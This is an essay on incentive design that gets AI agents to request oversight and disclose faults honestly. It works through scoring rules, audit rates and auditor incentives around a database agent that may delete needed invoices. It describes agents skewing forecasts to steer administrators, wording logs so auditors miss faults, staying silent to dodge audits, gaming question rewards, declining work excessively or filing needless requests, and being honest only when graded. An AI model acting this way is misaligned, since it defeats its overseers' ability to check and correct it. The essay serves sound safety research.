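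Confession training can separate its two rewards because the agent confesses after the task is over. By the time the database agent writes its report, the invoices are gone and the job has been scored, so the report can't change either. A request comes earlier and changes both. If the agent asks about the invoices, the administrator may archive them, take an hour to reply or cancel the job, and each of these affects the task reward. A designer can add a separate reward for an honest request, but the request will still affect the task reward.

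A confession describes something that has already happened, but a request for oversight often prevents the event it warns about, so its honesty is harder to check. If the agent deletes the invoices, the finance department will eventually find out whether it needed them. If the agent instead warns of a 30% risk and the administrator blocks the deletion, nobody learns whether the warning was sound.

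### When a forecast decides what happens

A designer could require the agent to attach a forecast to each action, such as "30% risk of a fault", and could reward accurate forecasts. The standard tool for this is a scoring rule, which gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p, and let S(p, q) be the score it then expects. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define it, a rule is proper if

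S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

for every p and q, so that no false report beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if every false report does worse.

One strictly proper scoring rule deducts (p - y)² points, where p is the agent's reported probability of a fault and y is 1 if the fault happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes the probability is q, its expected deduction is (p - q)² + q(1 - q). An agent that believes the risk is 30% expects to lose 0.21 points if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 10%.

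The guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose the administrator approves every deletion with a forecast below 10% and blocks the rest, and blocked deletions score 0 because there is no outcome to check. An agent that believes the risk is 5% expects to lose about 0.05 points if it reports 5%, but nothing if it claims 50% and gets the deletion blocked, so it has a reason to make needless requests.

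The designer might try to fix this by adding 1 point to every forecast that gets checked. In ordinary forecasting, this wouldn't change the incentives, since the forecaster would get the point whatever it reported. Here it reverses the problem. An agent that believes the risk is 30% gets 0 for an honest forecast, because the administrator blocks the deletion. If the agent claims 9%, the deletion goes ahead and the agent expects about 0.75 points. So the same scoring rule can reward false alarms or false reassurance, depending on the constant added.

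Forecasts can also steer a choice between two actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm that also applies to two ways of repairing the failed backup. Method A succeeds half the time and method B a quarter of the time, and the administrator will use whichever has the better forecast. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the agent is honest, the administrator uses A and the agent expects a score of log 0.5 = -0.69. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, the administrator uses B and the agent expects a score of 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = -0.56.

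The lie scores better because B's failure is easier to predict, and nobody tests the false forecast about A. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule avoids this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a more general impossibility result for standard scoring rules when forecasts influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues found in simulations that the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

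An agent that wants the job to continue has another reason to bias its forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a human expert who misreports demand for certain products to win research money for their own division.

Hudson discusses three remedies. The decision-maker can give every action some chance of being chosen, so that every forecast might be tested, but few administrators would agree to delete invoices at random. The decision-maker can also reward the agent according to how good the result is for them, but someone has to put a value on every result. The third remedy, which Hudson proposes, is to use two forecasters and give each one its score minus the other's. If both steer the administrator towards B, both get the same score for an easy forecast and neither gains. In small experiments, this training improved accuracy and could remove manipulation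 that a model had already learned. However, the main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and two copies of the same agent may both have overlooked the invoices.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits. Suppose a forecast pulls the true probability halfway towards itself, and an audit imposes an expected penalty of c times the squared error. With the quadratic rule and a true probability of 70%, the best forecast is 0.7 + 0.1/c, which is 80% when c = 1 and 71% when c = 10. A larger penalty brings the best forecast closer to the truth, but the two never match. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. A forecaster who is paid a fixed amount and faces only the audit does best by telling the truth.

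### Auditing the actions taken without asking

An audit can also reach cases where the agent never sent a request. Suppose a request costs the agent 1 point, and an action it is considering has a 30% chance of causing a fault. Auditors check a random share a of the actions it takes without asking, and each fault they find costs it 20 points. Acting alone has an expected penalty of

a × 0.3 × 20 = 6a,

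so asking pays once 6a exceeds 1, or once a exceeds 1/6. Auditing about 17% of the silent actions is enough.

This assumes that auditors recognise every fault they look at. If they recognise only a share d, the required audit share rises to 1/(6d).

| Faults the auditor recognises | Silent actions to audit |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 17% |
| **89%** | 19% |
| **50%** | 33% |
| **13.6%** | Impossible, since even auditing everything is not enough |

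The second and fourth rows use the rates at which Anthropic's automated check and its human testers blocked dangerous commands. An auditor with time and a full log should do better than a tester clicking through prompts. But the auditor may still have to ask the finance department whether a missing invoice mattered.

The agent's risk threshold also depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 20 and a quarter of silent actions audited, asking gives the agent a higher expected score only when the risk is above 20%. At that penalty, no audit rate would make it ask about a 4% risk, because it would lose only 0.8 points on average even if detection were certain. With a penalty of 100, auditing slightly more than a quarter of silent actions would be enough.

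Audits teach an agent to ask selectively only if it can tell risky actions from safe ones. If it can't distinguish the 310 accounts with invoices from the other 3,690, it will treat every deletion as equally risky, at about 8%. With a penalty of 20, asking would be worthwhile only if auditors checked more than 65% of deletions, and the agent would then ask about all 4,000.

A similar calculation applies to an agent that already knows of a fault and is deciding whether to hide it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) considers a proposer that gains V if a misleading report gets through and loses L if someone detects it. Ignoring the effort of writing each report, the proposer does at least as well by being honest when the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). If it would gain 5 points by hiding the fault and lose 20 if detected, a 20% chance of detection is enough.

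#### Auditors respond to incentives too

Raising the penalty for misbehaviour can lead to fewer audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that earns a reward for each catch but loses some reward for each check. Suppose misbehaviour is worth 1 point to the solver, and an audited solver gets 5 points less if it misbehaved. At equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of the work. If the difference rises to 10 points, the auditor checks only 10%.

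The amount of misbehaviour stays the same, because at the balance point it depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 5 points for a catch, loses 1 for each check and loses nothing extra for a false alarm, the solver misbehaves 20% of the time under either penalty. If the solver misbehaves less often than that, the auditor loses points on average by checking and stops, which makes misbehaviour attractive again. The larger penalty therefore leads to fewer checks without improving behaviour.

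Learning models may never settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as both sides adapt. In a programming task, the share of samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on a second set of tasks the solver made fewer errors partly because it declined much more often. When the researchers trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost everything. Similarly, a flat reward for asking would probably lead an agent to ask about almost everything.

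A designer can avoid the auditor's problem by fixing the audit rate in advance instead of rewarding auditors for what they find. The rate can vary by action. In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Out of 100,000 actions, that would be about 800, and auditing a sixth of them would take about 133 checks, which leaves time to audit a smaller fraction of the rest.

#### Audits should not follow the agent's own warnings

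Reviewers look hardest at whatever an agent flags. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can teach an agent to flag less. A model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, and an auditor with a limited budget checks some of these claims by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes. The checks are noisy, so even truthful claims are penalized slightly when checked. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that the model called important, the model can avoid the penalty by calling them unimportant.

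Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a simulated agent that cared only about its score:

| How the auditor chooses what to check | Effect on the agent's reports |
|---|---|
| **In proportion to reported importance** | Reports 37% of factors as having no influence when they had some |
| **The same, plus a bonus for reported factors** | Exaggerates factors that had no influence |
| **Independently of the report** | Reports everything truthfully |
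| **10% independently, the rest by reported importance** | Reports about 98% truthfully |

Five commercial language models made nearly the same switch when the researchers showed them the expected payoffs, but responded much less when they had to work out the incentive themselves. So today's models may not immediately exploit a bad audit rule, although training could teach them to.

These reports concerned influences on an answer, but the lesson also applies to an agent's requests and disclosures. If an administrator investigates the agent only when it raises a doubt, it can avoid trouble by staying silent. A bonus for each doubt would instead encourage requests made only to earn the bonus. Using part of the existing audit budget to check randomly chosen actions on which the agent raised no doubt makes silence less attractive without encouraging needless requests.

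### Penalties that teach concealment

An agent penalised for detected faults can improve its score by causing fewer faults or by making them harder to detect. Suppose auditors check a quarter of silent actions, so that the agent loses 1.5 points on average by acting alone and 1 point by asking. If it can word its log so that auditors recognise only a third of the faults, it loses only 0.5 points on average by acting alone, and so scores better by hiding faults than by asking.

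One obvious response is to penalize faults less when the agent discloses them. Let D be the penalty for a disclosed fault. An agent that has just lost the invoices expects to lose 0.25 × 20 = 5 points if it keeps quiet, so it will disclose the loss if D is below 5. But an agent that plans to act without asking and disclose any fault afterwards expects to lose 0.3 × D. Asking first loses 1 point, so the agent will ask only if D is above 3.3. The penalty must therefore be between 3.3 and 5 for the agent both to ask beforehand and to admit faults afterwards. That range disappears if the audit share falls to 1/6.

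Confession training deliberately falls outside this range. It does not penalise admissions, which encourages honest reports but gives the agent no reason to ask before acting. However, the ML Safety Newsletter warns that penalising admissions, by using confessions to train away bad behaviour, favours dishonest models that misbehave as well as honest models that don't.

If the agent can hide half its faults from auditors, the upper limit falls to 2.5, and no penalty achieves both aims. Reducing the deduction for each request helps more than adjusting D. If the deduction is 0.4 points instead of 1, the lower limit falls to 1.3, and a penalty of 2 works even when the agent hides half its faults.

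The agent must also be unable to predict which actions the auditors will check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of an OpenAI model different beliefs about what its grader rewards. When a version from late in training believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke promises far less often, at a rate of 9%. Such a model might be honest mainly when it expects someone to grade its honesty, and a fixed audit schedule would let it predict when that will happen.

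### Scoring a question by what the answer changed

When asking for review carries little penalty, agents tend to ask needlessly, unless requests that make no difference lose reward overall. One way to arrange this is to complete the task twice in training, with and without the reviewer's answer. The agent's reward is how much the answer improves the result, minus a small penalty for the interruption. The agent then loses reward if it asks whether to merge two identical records, or if it seeks approval for thousands of safe deletions to shift the blame.

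A request can be worthwhile even if the answer usually changes nothing. Suppose the administrator's answer has a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 20 points, and each interruption subtracts 1 point. The agent gains 19 points in three cases out of ten and loses 1 in the other seven, for an average gain of 5. A person who judged these requests one at a time might call most of them needless.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that makes a similar comparison before asking. The agent keeps several guesses about what the user wants, estimates how well its action would suit each one, and weighs how much an answer would improve its choice against the burden of asking. It also considers acting at once and letting the user correct the result. That is often best for a reversible step such as archiving an account, but the user can't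 correct a permanent deletion afterward.

Agents could game these comparisons by making the result without an answer look worse. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* guards against this by using a frozen model to estimate how much a reply helps. If the agent's own probabilities set the baseline, an agent that became worse at working alone would earn more for each question. An answer that raised the probability to 80% would earn a reward of log 2 = 0.69 from a baseline of 40%, but log 8 = 2.08 from 10%. Splitting one question into several doesn't increase the total reward either, because the logarithms for the parts add up to the logarithm for the whole.

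The frozen model still rewards the agent for asking about something it could have looked up. The designer could instead compare the answer with what a reference agent achieves by continuing alone with the same tools, but this requires a second run.

An agent could also create the problem it asks about, for example by starting the deletions before checking the backup and then asking for help. A designer should measure the value of that help from the start of the task, because measuring from the moment of the question makes it look valuable when it only repairs damage the agent caused.

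If the agent never asked, an auditor could add an answer instead of removing one. The auditor would pick at random an action the agent took without asking, give the agent the answer a reviewer would have given, and rerun the step on a copy of the database. If the answer would have saved the invoices, the agent should have asked, and the designer can penalise its silence even if nobody has noticed the loss yet.
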